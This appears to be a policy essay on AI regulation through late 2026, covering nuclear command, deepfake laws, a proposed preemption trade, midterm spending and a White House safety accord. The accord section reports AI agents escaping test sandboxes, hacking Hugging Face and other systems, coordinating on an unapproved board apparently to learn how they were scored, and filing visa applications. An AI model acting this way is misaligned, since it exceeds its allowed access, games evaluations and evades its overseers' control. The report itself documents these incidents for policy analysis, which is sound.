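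Governments are adding AI to nuclear weapons systems faster than they are agreeing on how to limit it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* says this is already happening without the safety frameworks needed to manage it, and calls for new reviews in every country with nuclear weapons. In November 2026, the Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* still called for agreements that would turn the broad principle of human control into "operational safeguards".

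Automated launch also has some attractions. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. An enemy might hope that a president would hesitate to retaliate, or would die in the first strike, but could not expect the same of a machine. The Soviet Union worried enough about losing its leaders to build Perimeter, a system that could pass launch authority to officers in a bunker, but it reportedly left the final step to people.

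### The Take It Down Act

Realistic AI-made sexual images, or sexual deepfakes, were already common when Congress acted. Representative Gus Bilirakis told the House about a teacher in his Florida district who had used AI and yearbook photographs to make explicit images of students. Bilirakis said the police could not charge the teacher over all of the images because the law did not cover the AI-generated ones (Congressional Record's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025)).

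The Act's main Senate sponsors were Ted Cruz, a Republican who sided with Musk and Andreessen in the party's split over AI, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat who later co-sponsored the DNA-screening bill. According to IAPP's *Take It Down Act*, the Senate passed the bill unanimously on 13 February 2025. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2 on 28 April, and Trump signed it on 19 May. Melania Trump had campaigned for it. A bipartisan House caucus counted more than 120 companies and organisations as supporters, including Meta and Google, which had both opposed SB 1047.

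The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) describes seven offences, which the table combines by type.

| Offence | Maximum sentence if the image shows an adult | Maximum sentence if it shows a minor |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a real or fake intimate image | 2 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish a real one | 2 years | 3 years |
| Threatening to publish a fake one | 18 months | 30 months |

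The Act covers a fake if a reasonable person could not tell it from a real image. If the fake shows an adult, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly published it without that person's consent and either meant to cause harm or did cause it. They must also show that the image is not a matter of public concern and that the person had not voluntarily exposed what it depicts in a public or commercial setting. The Act does not criminalize generating an image and keeping it, and it places no duties on the companies that make image generators.

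Since 19 May 2026, websites and apps that host users' content have had a separate duty to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person it shows, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the consumer-protection regulator, enforces this.

### The dispute over removal

The free-speech objections were mostly about the 48-hour rule. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, opposed it, as did the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns against the abuse the law is meant to stop. Opponents argued that people would use the rule to have lawful material taken down, and that the user who posted it would have no way to challenge the decision. Thomas Massie, one of the two House members who voted against the bill, called it "ripe for abuse".

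The Act gives platforms good reason to remove too much. They are safe from legal claims if they delete a lawful image in good faith, but risk a penalty if they wrongly leave an image up. The removal rule also lacks the exemption for matters of public concern that applies to the crimes involving adults. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025) warns of trouble for any service that hosts other people's content and calls the technology industry's support for the law "shortsighted".

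Supporters replied that victims struggled to get images removed, even from platforms that had promised to help. They could also point to the highest courts of six states, which had upheld similar state laws against free-speech challenges. Those rulings are a good answer to objections about the criminal offences, but they do little to support the 48-hour rule, which the Congressional Research Service notes is the main difference between the Act and those state laws. Courts may also have to decide whether the rule covers deepfakes, because the removal section refers to "intimate visual depictions" and not the "digital forgeries" named in the criminal section.

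### The European ban on "nudification"

The European Union went further and banned some of the tools. In late December 2025, X introduced a picture-editing feature for Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, and users soon posted large numbers of sexualised images of women and girls on the site. Both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, then proposed adding a ban to the AI Act, the EU's main AI law (Seck and Maier, 2026, *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*).

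They did this through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law meant mainly to simplify the AI Act and delay parts of it. Parliament backed its version by 569 votes to 45 in March 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* press release. It backed the final text by 423 to 57 in June, with 174 abstentions, according to its *AI Act* press release. Arba Kokalari, one of the two members who led work on the law, told entrepreneurs that Parliament was "pressing the pause button on the AI Act", and in the same speech welcomed the ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. So at least one politician who wanted lighter regulation of AI also wanted part of this prohibition.

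The votes were on the whole package, so they are a poor measure of support for the ban. European Digital Rights (EDRi), Amnesty International and other groups urged members to reject the package because it delayed and weakened other safeguards. They also thought legislators had rushed the new prohibitions and added them by the wrong procedure (EDRi, *The AI Omnibus*, 2026). Some members may have voted no because they wanted stricter rules.

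The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) forbids companies to put an AI system on the market if they intend it to make sexual images of identifiable people without consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also forbids them to market a system that people could foreseeably and repeatedly use for this, unless the company has taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it. The ban also applies to organisations and professionals that deliberately use an AI system to make such material, but the AI Act does not cover purely personal use.

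A general image generator can therefore stay on sale if it refuses requests to undress people, filters its output, and fixes the workarounds that users discover, but an app that undresses anyone on request cannot, even if its maker calls it a photo editor. Companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of annual turnover, and national authorities do most of the enforcement, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026). The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

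Seck and Maier of the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe supported the aim but saw problems in the March drafts. No safeguard works every time, and the drafts gave little detail about which would be enough. Checking consent could threaten privacy, especially for sex workers. Filters might also block lawful images. Many of the Grok images showed women in bikinis, which the ban might not cover.

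The final law answers some of this by listing possible safeguards, such as training a model to refuse, and judging them against the state of the art. The European Commission is also consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). But the privacy problem remains, because companies whose systems are meant to make intimate images must still have a reliable way to collect consent. The law also still exempts realistic images that do not reveal intimate parts.

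The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, but nine of the ten most popular nudification sites were still available in the EU that afternoon. The ten sites had received over 38 million visits worldwide in October, including more than six million from the EU. "A ban that nobody enforces is like a speed limit without speed cameras," said Lena Schilling, a Green member of the European Parliament who has been a target of deepfakes (NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026)). One day is too short to judge a law, and the Commission had already asked Apple, Google and Meta how they were keeping nudification tools from spreading.

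Small foreign sites will be harder to reach than Apple or Google. For *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked about one in six of the women to deepfake pornography, but found manipulated images still online for only eight. They argue that most of the harm comes from small sites, often based outside the EU, and recommend putting duties on the app stores, payment companies and hosts that these sites depend on. They also note that EU law sets no fixed deadline for removing images, while American and British rules allow 48 hours.

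### Which ban is the better test

The nuclear statement is a weak test of agreement because governments currently give up so little by making it. Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research was similar before 2016 because researchers could not yet keep embryos alive long enough to break it. The statement would become a better test if a government came to believe automated retaliation would make it safer. Outsiders would also struggle to recognise a breach, since they can photograph a missile silo but not the software that controls it.

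The bans on sexual images restrict things that people were already doing and selling. Anyone can visit a website and check whether it still offers to undress people in photos, and victims have a strong reason to report an image. The two sides still agreed after lawmakers added prison sentences and large fines, though the 48-hour rule lost the support of some groups that wanted the abuse to stop.

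The law, however, mostly burdens nudification sites, which belong to neither camp and have few public defenders. Frontier developers have to pay for filters and other safeguards, but they can keep making their models more capable. Safety advocates give up nothing, and the law does little about the catastrophes they fear most. The two camps do agree on this practice, but their agreement barely addresses their dispute over the pace of AI development.

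### The call to prohibit superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, published its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. The statement called for a prohibition on developing AI that would greatly outperform all humans at nearly every mental task, until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

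The signatories were politically diverse and included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Steve Bannon, former Obama national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not sign, though all three signed the DNA-screening letter eight months later.

Ball replied on X that the statement was too vague to turn into policy. He had a point, because it did not specify who would decide that scientists agreed, how anyone would measure public support, or which research had to stop in the meantime. Its supporters could answer that a short public statement need not be a draft law, but a law would have to settle these questions. The 2023 forecasting study gives little reason to expect a consensus, since two months of discussion hardly changed how likely its participants thought a catastrophe was.

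Accelerationists also have objections that better drafting would not remove. Andreessen's argument that delay causes deaths would apply for as long as the prohibition lasted. A worldwide ban would also need an organisation powerful enough to enforce it on every company and government, and many of the people Buterin described fear such an organisation more than they fear AI.

### Banning a use and banning a capability

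The prohibition in the EU's law on sexual images "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" of AI to generate or alter images. A model that draws the human body well is useful in medicine, fashion and film, and companies can keep selling it for those purposes. Under a ban on superintelligence, by contrast, people would lose the good uses along with the bad ones.

A forbidden use is also easier to recognise than a forbidden capability, because somebody publishes an image or sells an app. A ban on a capability has to stop developers before they have it, and nobody can say exactly which training run would produce superintelligence. Regulators would have to limit something they can measure, such as computing power, which would also stop some harmless projects. Limits on recursive self-improvement raise much the same problem.

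The distinction is imperfect because the EU requires companies to build safeguards into their products, which in practice limits what those products can do. Companies can accept this because blocking one kind of image leaves a model nearly as useful as before, but nobody has shown how to remove only the dangerous abilities of a superintelligence.

Many safety advocates think a ban on uses would come too late for superintelligence. Governments can punish someone who misuses an image generator, and its maker can fix it afterwards, but if a superintelligence escaped human control, there might be nobody left to do either. Accelerationists who think this unlikely see no reason to prohibit the technology before anyone has misused it. The two camps can agree to ban a use without agreeing on how dangerous AI will become, but whether to ban the capability depends largely on that question.

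## The proposed trade of federal safety rules for an end to state AI laws

In 2025, some safety advocates and accelerationists began to discuss a trade. Safety advocates would get federal rules for frontier models, and accelerationists would get preemption, meaning that federal law would override the state AI laws they objected to. This would not quite be agreement on specific practices, because each side would accept something it disliked to get something it wanted, but it could have produced binding rules that neither camp would fight. Many people liked the idea, but the two sides never reached a deal. By December 2026, the leading bills in Congress included the safety rules without preemption.

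### A moratorium with nothing in return

Supporters of preemption first sought it without offering federal safety rules in return. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 214 to pass a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee pointed out that the wording covered any state law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI.

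The moratorium went further than some of the largest companies had asked, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. Google had wanted preemption together with a national framework for frontier models, and OpenAI had wanted a "purely voluntary" framework, but the moratorium came with no framework.

On 1 July 2025 the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, had led the campaign against it, as Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* recounts. The margin exaggerates the opposition. Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank, attributes the result largely to how the drafters had adapted the moratorium to the rules for budget bills. Ted Cruz, its main champion, voted to remove it and then promised to bring it back.

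A new moratorium would be harder to pass outside a budget bill, because budget bills need only a simple majority in the Senate and most other bills need 60 votes. LawAI, a legal research institute, pointed out in late 2025 that Republicans would need the votes of seven Democratic senators. It concluded that a moratorium had a realistic chance only if it came with some substantive federal AI policy, which gave safety advocates bargaining power.

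### The Curve and the case for a deal

The Curve is a three-day conference in Berkeley, California, for safety advocates, accelerationists, laboratory researchers and policy advisers. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, writes in *A Coalition For The Future* that a "grand bargain" on preemption dominated many of the private conversations there in October 2025. Most of the people he met would have enacted the deal if they could, but he also found deep distrust. Many of those present had fought each other over SB 1047, and each side suspected that the other wanted an advantage more than a deal. The conversations were also informal, and the participants could not commit the organisations they worked for.

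Leicht's full case for the trade, *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, rests on a prediction that both camps would soon lose influence. Leicht argued that voters were starting to worry about AI, but mostly about jobs and children, and that politicians would respond with laws that did nothing about catastrophic risks. Accelerationists would find it harder to resist regulation as public anger grew, so they were about as powerful as they would be for some time.

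Leicht thought safety advocates were wrong to expect the same anger to help them. They belonged to a broad coalition that could defeat a moratorium, because a moratorium threatened the laws each member cared about most. But if they got a clause about testing frontier models into a child-safety bill, and the industry offered to stop opposing the bill if the clause came out, child-safety groups would have little reason to risk their bill to keep it.

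Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot coordinate with candidates), launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Leicht imagined it calling congressional offices, mentioning its budget, and listing the safety groups it hoped they weren't talking to. In that scenario, many offices would stop taking those groups' calls because few voters cared about frontier safety. A deal would free both camps' money for other purposes.

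### What each side needed

The proposals differed over how strong the federal rules should be. That October, Ball published a draft law in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, under the title *Be It Enacted*. The draft would require developers that spent heavily on AI research to disclose how they evaluated and reduced catastrophic risks. Companies with widely used language models would have to publish how they intended the models to behave, along with any changes they made for children. Ball wanted no rules about how to build AI.

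Leicht thought this would not be enough for safety advocates, who already had most of the risk disclosures through California's SB 53 and saw little danger of losing them. They would risk their alliances by accepting the trade, so he expected them to need at least light-touch testing before release or minimal regulation of the companies themselves.

Ball and Leicht both wanted preemption to extend beyond frontier safety. Ball proposed a three-year ban on new state laws aimed at AI developers in four areas: algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, mental health and disclosure. States could still apply their general laws on matters like consumer protection, civil rights and privacy. Leicht asked safety advocates not to add other causes to the bill. This part of the trade is awkward because safety advocates would gain rules about catastrophes by giving up state laws on discrimination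 and mental health that matter more to other people.

The timing of the two halves also mattered. Under Ball's draft, preemption would end after three years while the disclosure duties would be permanent, which favored safety advocates. But preemption can start on the day the president signs, while a federal regulator needs time to write rules and hire staff. One supporter of a later bill, quoted by Capitol Releases, asked that state laws stay in force until "their federal replacements are ready".

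Leicht wanted the early talks to be private because a safety group that publicly offered to give up state laws would anger its allies, and the other side might see the offer as a sign of desperation. Outsiders therefore can't tell how close any private talks came to a deal.

### From the defence bill to the FRONTIER Act

Republican leaders meanwhile kept trying to get preemption without the trade. In November 2025 they tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes (Quinlan (2025), *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). BusinessGhana's *The race to regulate AI sparks shutdown* reported that negotiators were considering letting states keep some authority over children's safety and transparency. The defence bill still went ahead without preemption.

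On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told agencies to identify burdensome ones. The president cannot repeal state laws by executive order, so the administration still needed judges or Congress to invalidate them. Early in 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that would have overridden state rules on AI development and replaced them with very little.

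On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a serious version of the trade, a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. Developers would also have had to follow those frameworks, report incidents and submit to outside audits, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from Trahan's office.

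In exchange, the draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws about how people use them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) found that even the draft's effect on SB 53 and similar laws was hard to describe. Trahan's office said the bill would "federalize" those laws, but the bill did not distinguish federalizing from preempting. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that the bill would not override them.

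Safety groups objected at once. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), said the draft turned a floor for state legislation into a federal ceiling, meaning that states could no longer add stricter rules. LawAI thought that Congress should reject the draft as written, but that a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

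Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks taking comments and narrowed the preemption, according to Capitol Releases. The resulting bill, the FRONTIER Act, was introduced on 21 July. It kept the frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, and would create an under secretary of commerce to oversee them. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a developer's activities when a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). Federal rules would take precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosure (FAI).

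This was probably the closest the trade came to succeeding. Obernolte wanted uniform national rules, and he had backed a bill that let the government stop a frontier model, which SB 53 does not allow. Some critics of the June draft changed their minds, but ARI still objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* to the remaining preemption and the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

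That summer, AI agents escaped their developers' control in several incidents, and safety groups began asking for more. On 16 September, ARI (2026) and allies including Encode, the Future of Life Institute and Consumer Reports wrote to the Senate's leaders. They demanded binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits, and federal minimum rules that states could exceed. The last demand effectively rejects the trade, since states could keep passing their own AI laws and accelerationists would get nothing for accepting federal rules. Trump still opposed regulation, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress.

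In October a leaked draft bill from Anthropic, the company that had given the most to the campaign for binding rules, also combined outside assessments with preemption. The draft offered accelerationists better terms than Obernolte had, and safety advocates were furious. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, gives several reasons for their anger. Evaluators could certify themselves, the government would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model, and state legislatures and courts could not suspend a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. Anthropic's head of federal affairs conceded that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

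### The super PACs and the midterms

By then both camps were spending heavily on the November elections. Leading the Future wanted light regulation and a single set of national rules. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, jointly gave another $25 million. Public First, the rival network, wanted stronger safeguards and got most of its money from Anthropic and its staff.

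Published totals for the contest differ mostly because they count different things. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives $250 million, about $170 million of it from the cryptocurrency industry. The remaining $80 million or so matches the $79 million for AI alone in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), which uses White's tracker. Gage's total is lower, at $72.3 million, and comes from a different tracker that covers spending reported by 6 November.

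Gage divides the $72.3 million into $27.9 million from the accelerationist side and $44.4 million from the "pro-safety" side. The $44.4 million includes the AI Populists' committees, so it overstates what Public First spent. It also isn't simply a measure of Anthropic's gifts to Public First's nonprofit, because Anthropic barred the use of that money on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). Sledge's total of $50.7 million covers only spending by Leading the Future and Public First in the primaries.

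Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's frontier AI law, ran in a congressional primary in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost in June, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. The two networks then mostly avoided close races. In late October, Sledge calculated that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election seats.

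On 3 November Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it had entered. Its biggest loss was in South Carolina, where it backed the Republican Darline Graham for the Senate. Press reports put its spending there at $4.8 million, though Gage found only $3.2 million in federal records. The Democrats that Public First backed won, including Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, but most of its Republicans lost.

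Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and won control of both chambers, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). Such large gains make it hard to tell what the AI money achieved for anyone. The results for the Republicans backed by Public First suggest that support for AI safety was not enough to save a candidate.

The election results still weakened the accelerationists' bargaining position. They had relied on politicians' fear of their money, and their network became less frightening after losing its close races, even though it had just over $20 million left and plans for 2028. They also lost the Republican majorities that had twice tried to pass preemption. Safety advocates could now expect friendlier committees and had less reason to give up state laws. But a bill would still need 60 votes in the Senate and, in practice, Trump's signature. Klaassen, Klonick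 and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think the elections could bring a federal standard without ending the patchwork of state laws.

### Three bills without preemption

Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November (Targeted News Service). Obernolte had not formally joined the new version, though Trahan said the two were still talking. Two stronger proposals followed in early December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and a system for evaluating advanced AI, and let the government block dangerous models. The table is based on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

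| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan, Democrat | Adam Schiff, Democrat | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats; Celeste Maloy, Republican |
| Status in early December 2026 | Revised version of a bill in committee | Introduced in the Senate | Discussion draft |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
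| Main control | No binding federal safety standards, but the government can block a dangerous model | Approval required before release | Models must meet government standards before release |
| Overrides stronger state laws | No | No | No |

The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

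None of the three is law. The original FRONTIER Act was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. That bill and the MONITOR Act will lapse in January, as will the DNA-screening bills.

The bills count against part of Leicht's prediction. He had expected the public to focus on jobs and children, and saw no obvious way for frontier safety to become a popular cause. A year later, after the summer's incidents, legislators were writing bills about frontier models without asking safety advocates for anything in return. Leicht may still be right that such bills can't pass. A Republican president and at least some Republican senators would have to accept them, and preemption is the obvious demand for them to make in exchange.

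### How a good trade can fail

The people Leicht met may have been right that both camps would gain from the deal. A simple example with invented numbers, where higher is better, shows why the camps might still not agree to it.

| Outcome | Safety advocates | Accelerationists |
|---|---|---|
| Federal safety rules and preemption | 5 | 5 |
| Federal safety rules only | 8 | 0 |
| Preemption only | 0 | 8 |
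| No deal, and a fight with even odds | 3 | 3 |

The last row assumes that the winner of a fight gets everything it wants, worth 8, the loser gets 0, and each side spends 1 on the campaign. With even odds, each side can expect half of 8, minus 1, which is 3 and less than it would get from the deal.

If preemption takes effect first and Congress promises to write the safety rules later, accelerationists get 5 if they then help to pass the rules and 8 if they stall. Safety advocates can anticipate this. If they think accelerationists will help with probability *p*, the deal is worth 5*p* to them, which is more than 3 only if *p* is above 60%. After the SB 1047 fight, few of them would have trusted accelerationists that much. Accelerationists face the same problem if the safety rules come first.

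Putting the federal safety rules and the preemption of state laws in one law helps, but the rules could still go unwritten or unenforced, because the Commerce Department would be responsible for them and it answered to a president who opposed regulation. Congress could deal with this by delaying preemption until the federal rules were in force, or by ending preemption if a later government stopped enforcing them.

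Careful drafting doesn't help if both sides are too confident. If each side thinks it has an 80% chance of winning outright, it expects 80% of 8, minus 1, or 5.4, and turns down a deal worth 5. Either side will refuse the deal if it puts its own chances above 75%. The two sides can't both be right about having an 80% chance, because their chances can't add up to 160%.

Overconfidence explains more of what happened than distrust about which half of the trade would come first. In late 2025 accelerationists had a president on their side, $100 million for elections, and two possible ways to get preemption without accepting safety rules in return, through the defence bill and the courts. By the autumn of 2026 safety advocates had public opinion and the polls on their side. Each side most wanted a deal when it was weakest, and by then the other side saw less need for one. The FRONTIER Act put both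 halves of the trade in one text, so distrust about the order should have mattered less, yet safety groups' demands grew.

The example also leaves out child-safety groups, unions, state officials and populists in both parties, who had not agreed to any trade and had helped to defeat the moratorium. Even if safety advocates and accelerationists had agreed completely, they might still have lost the vote.

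### Who each side blames

Safety advocates say accelerationists never offered enough. They say the moratorium and the White House framework gave them almost nothing, and the June draft asked for too much in return. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised that draft's attention to catastrophic risk but said a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

Accelerationists blame the states and the people who encourage them. *After Reconciliation*, an accelerationist essay written after the Senate vote, argues that preemption "was never about weakening consumer protections" and that small companies cannot follow many inconsistent rules. Vance said preemption was needed to stop "progressive" states from controlling AI's future. Ball complained of the "rapaciousness" with which states were regulating AI, and suspected that legislators were really angry about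 social media. The October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence also made a trade harder. Leicht wrote that it confirmed many observers' worst fears about the safety movement.

Leicht had been one of the deal's strongest supporters, and in 2025 he faulted both sides. In *Failing the Future* (April 2026), he mostly blamed accelerationists. He argued that they had spent their best months demanding "empty" preemption, and that their talk of a national framework looked like cover for stalling. Their attacks on Bores, a moderate, had brought him donations and attention.

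This is fair for the period Leicht was writing about, but it fits the months after July less well. By then a Republican had accepted audits and an emergency power to halt a model, and the largest safety coalition responded by insisting that states keep the right to pass stricter rules. It was safety advocates who turned down the trade, though they had good reasons to think they could get more by waiting.

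## Voluntary commitments and the September 2026 White House accord

On 29 September 2026, while Congress argued about safety rules and preemption, Donald Trump and senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord, which needed no vote in Congress, is a voluntary promise of internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The executives were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Amodei had been calling for slower development, and Brockman was one of the largest donors to the accelerationists' election campaign, so the accord looks like agreement between the two camps on specific practices.

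*AISN #83* points out that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The accord is not about the superintelligence that many safety advocates had asked governments to prohibit a year earlier.

### The incidents behind the accord

Developers measure a model's hacking skills by giving it hacking tasks in an environment that is supposed to be cut off from the outside world. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in such a test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unapproved message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to find out how OpenAI scored the test.

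Anthropic also reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta disclosed a testing incident too. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

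Safety advocates saw the incidents as early signs of AI escaping human control. Accelerationists who don't expect human extinction could see them as ordinary security failures and still want better controls, because a company whose model breaks into someone else's computers may face angry customers, prosecutors and lawsuits. OpenAI was already facing a class action over the Hugging Face incident.

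### Four layers

Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* and Mascellino describe them in similar terms:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. They should cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways.
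2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from everyone involved in the other layers, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Suppose a company has an alarm that should go off when a model under test tries to reach the internet. The internal team might stage a fake escape to test the alarm. The outside auditor could repeat the exercise or examine the team's records. If the alarm failed, both would tell the board committee, which would have to make sure engineers fixed it.

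The companies also promised to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, but the companies committed to them either way.

### What the accord leaves out

In the example, the company could release the model before anyone repaired the alarm. The accord gives neither the auditor nor the government the power to stop a release, and it sets no level of risk at which a company must stop. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* found no mention of repercussions for a company that breaks its promises. Companies also appear free to choose their own evaluators, and they don't have to publish what the evaluators find.

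The word "independent" has no definition either. Desai (2026), the CEO of Schellman, argued in *Fortune* that two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. One might hire a firm that had helped design the controls it was assessing. Another might give the auditor a task so narrow that it excluded the largest risks, and customers could then mistake a clean report for a general endorsement. Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of their business ties to the developer, and reports that state what the audit didn't cover.

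Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter standards, but her objection is a good one. The developer pays the auditor, can replace it next year, and controls what it sees. Financial auditors work under the same pressure, but they have professional standards and regulation, and AI auditors have very little of either. Desai also warns against audits that small developers can't afford, which was one of Andreessen Horowitz's complaints about SB 1047.

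The accord's promise of an outside audit is more specific than "models should be tested before release" because it names who should do the checking. But it is much weaker than a rule that lets an outside body block a release.

### Deadlines in December

The accord had no dates at first. On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to lead the government's work on AI. Its leaders include the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The force's first action came after an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman (cited in Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*).

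The task force then told companies to report such incidents, which the accord had not clearly required. It warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Governments don't usually talk about self-regulation this way, though the accord gave the task force no penalty to impose.

On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on deadlines, which the White House published that evening. The table is based on Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

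| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own to keep watch on the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan, with dates, for introducing technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of the board meet and check compliance |

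Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor, which broke the story, as saying that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement". The deadlines make some breaches easy to recognise. For example, anyone can check whether Meta has an auditor on 1 January by asking for the auditor's name.

The other promises are looser. The accord sets no deadline for the audits themselves, so a company could hire an auditor in December and wait a year for the first report. Each company writes its own minimum standards and only has to "aim" to hold the board meeting. By early December, none of the deadlines had passed.

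### What the signatories thought they had signed

Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote on X that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Basu took this to mean that Sacks considered the job done.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. He also praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and said it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex. That remark is at odds with the accord's third layer, which is an outside auditor. Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry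 accord*).

Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* quotes Zuckerberg telling reporters that "this is a start," almost the same words Amodei used. But a start could lead to better industry standards or to binding law, and Meta had fought SB 1047 while Anthropic was paying for a campaign for federal rules. Huang denied any conflict between innovation and safety. Amodei said the companies had to "win safely" and that ways of dealing with AI's "very real risks" were still under discussion.

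Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) called the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, but noted that questions remained (*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*). Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, however, told NPR that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

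People who disagree about regulation accepted the same four layers, as Sunstein would expect when an agreement stays close to particulars. The remark about future law is abstract enough to keep everyone in agreement until somebody drafts a bill, because Amodei can read it as a promise of more to come and Sacks as something that may never be needed.

### The promises of 2023 and 2024

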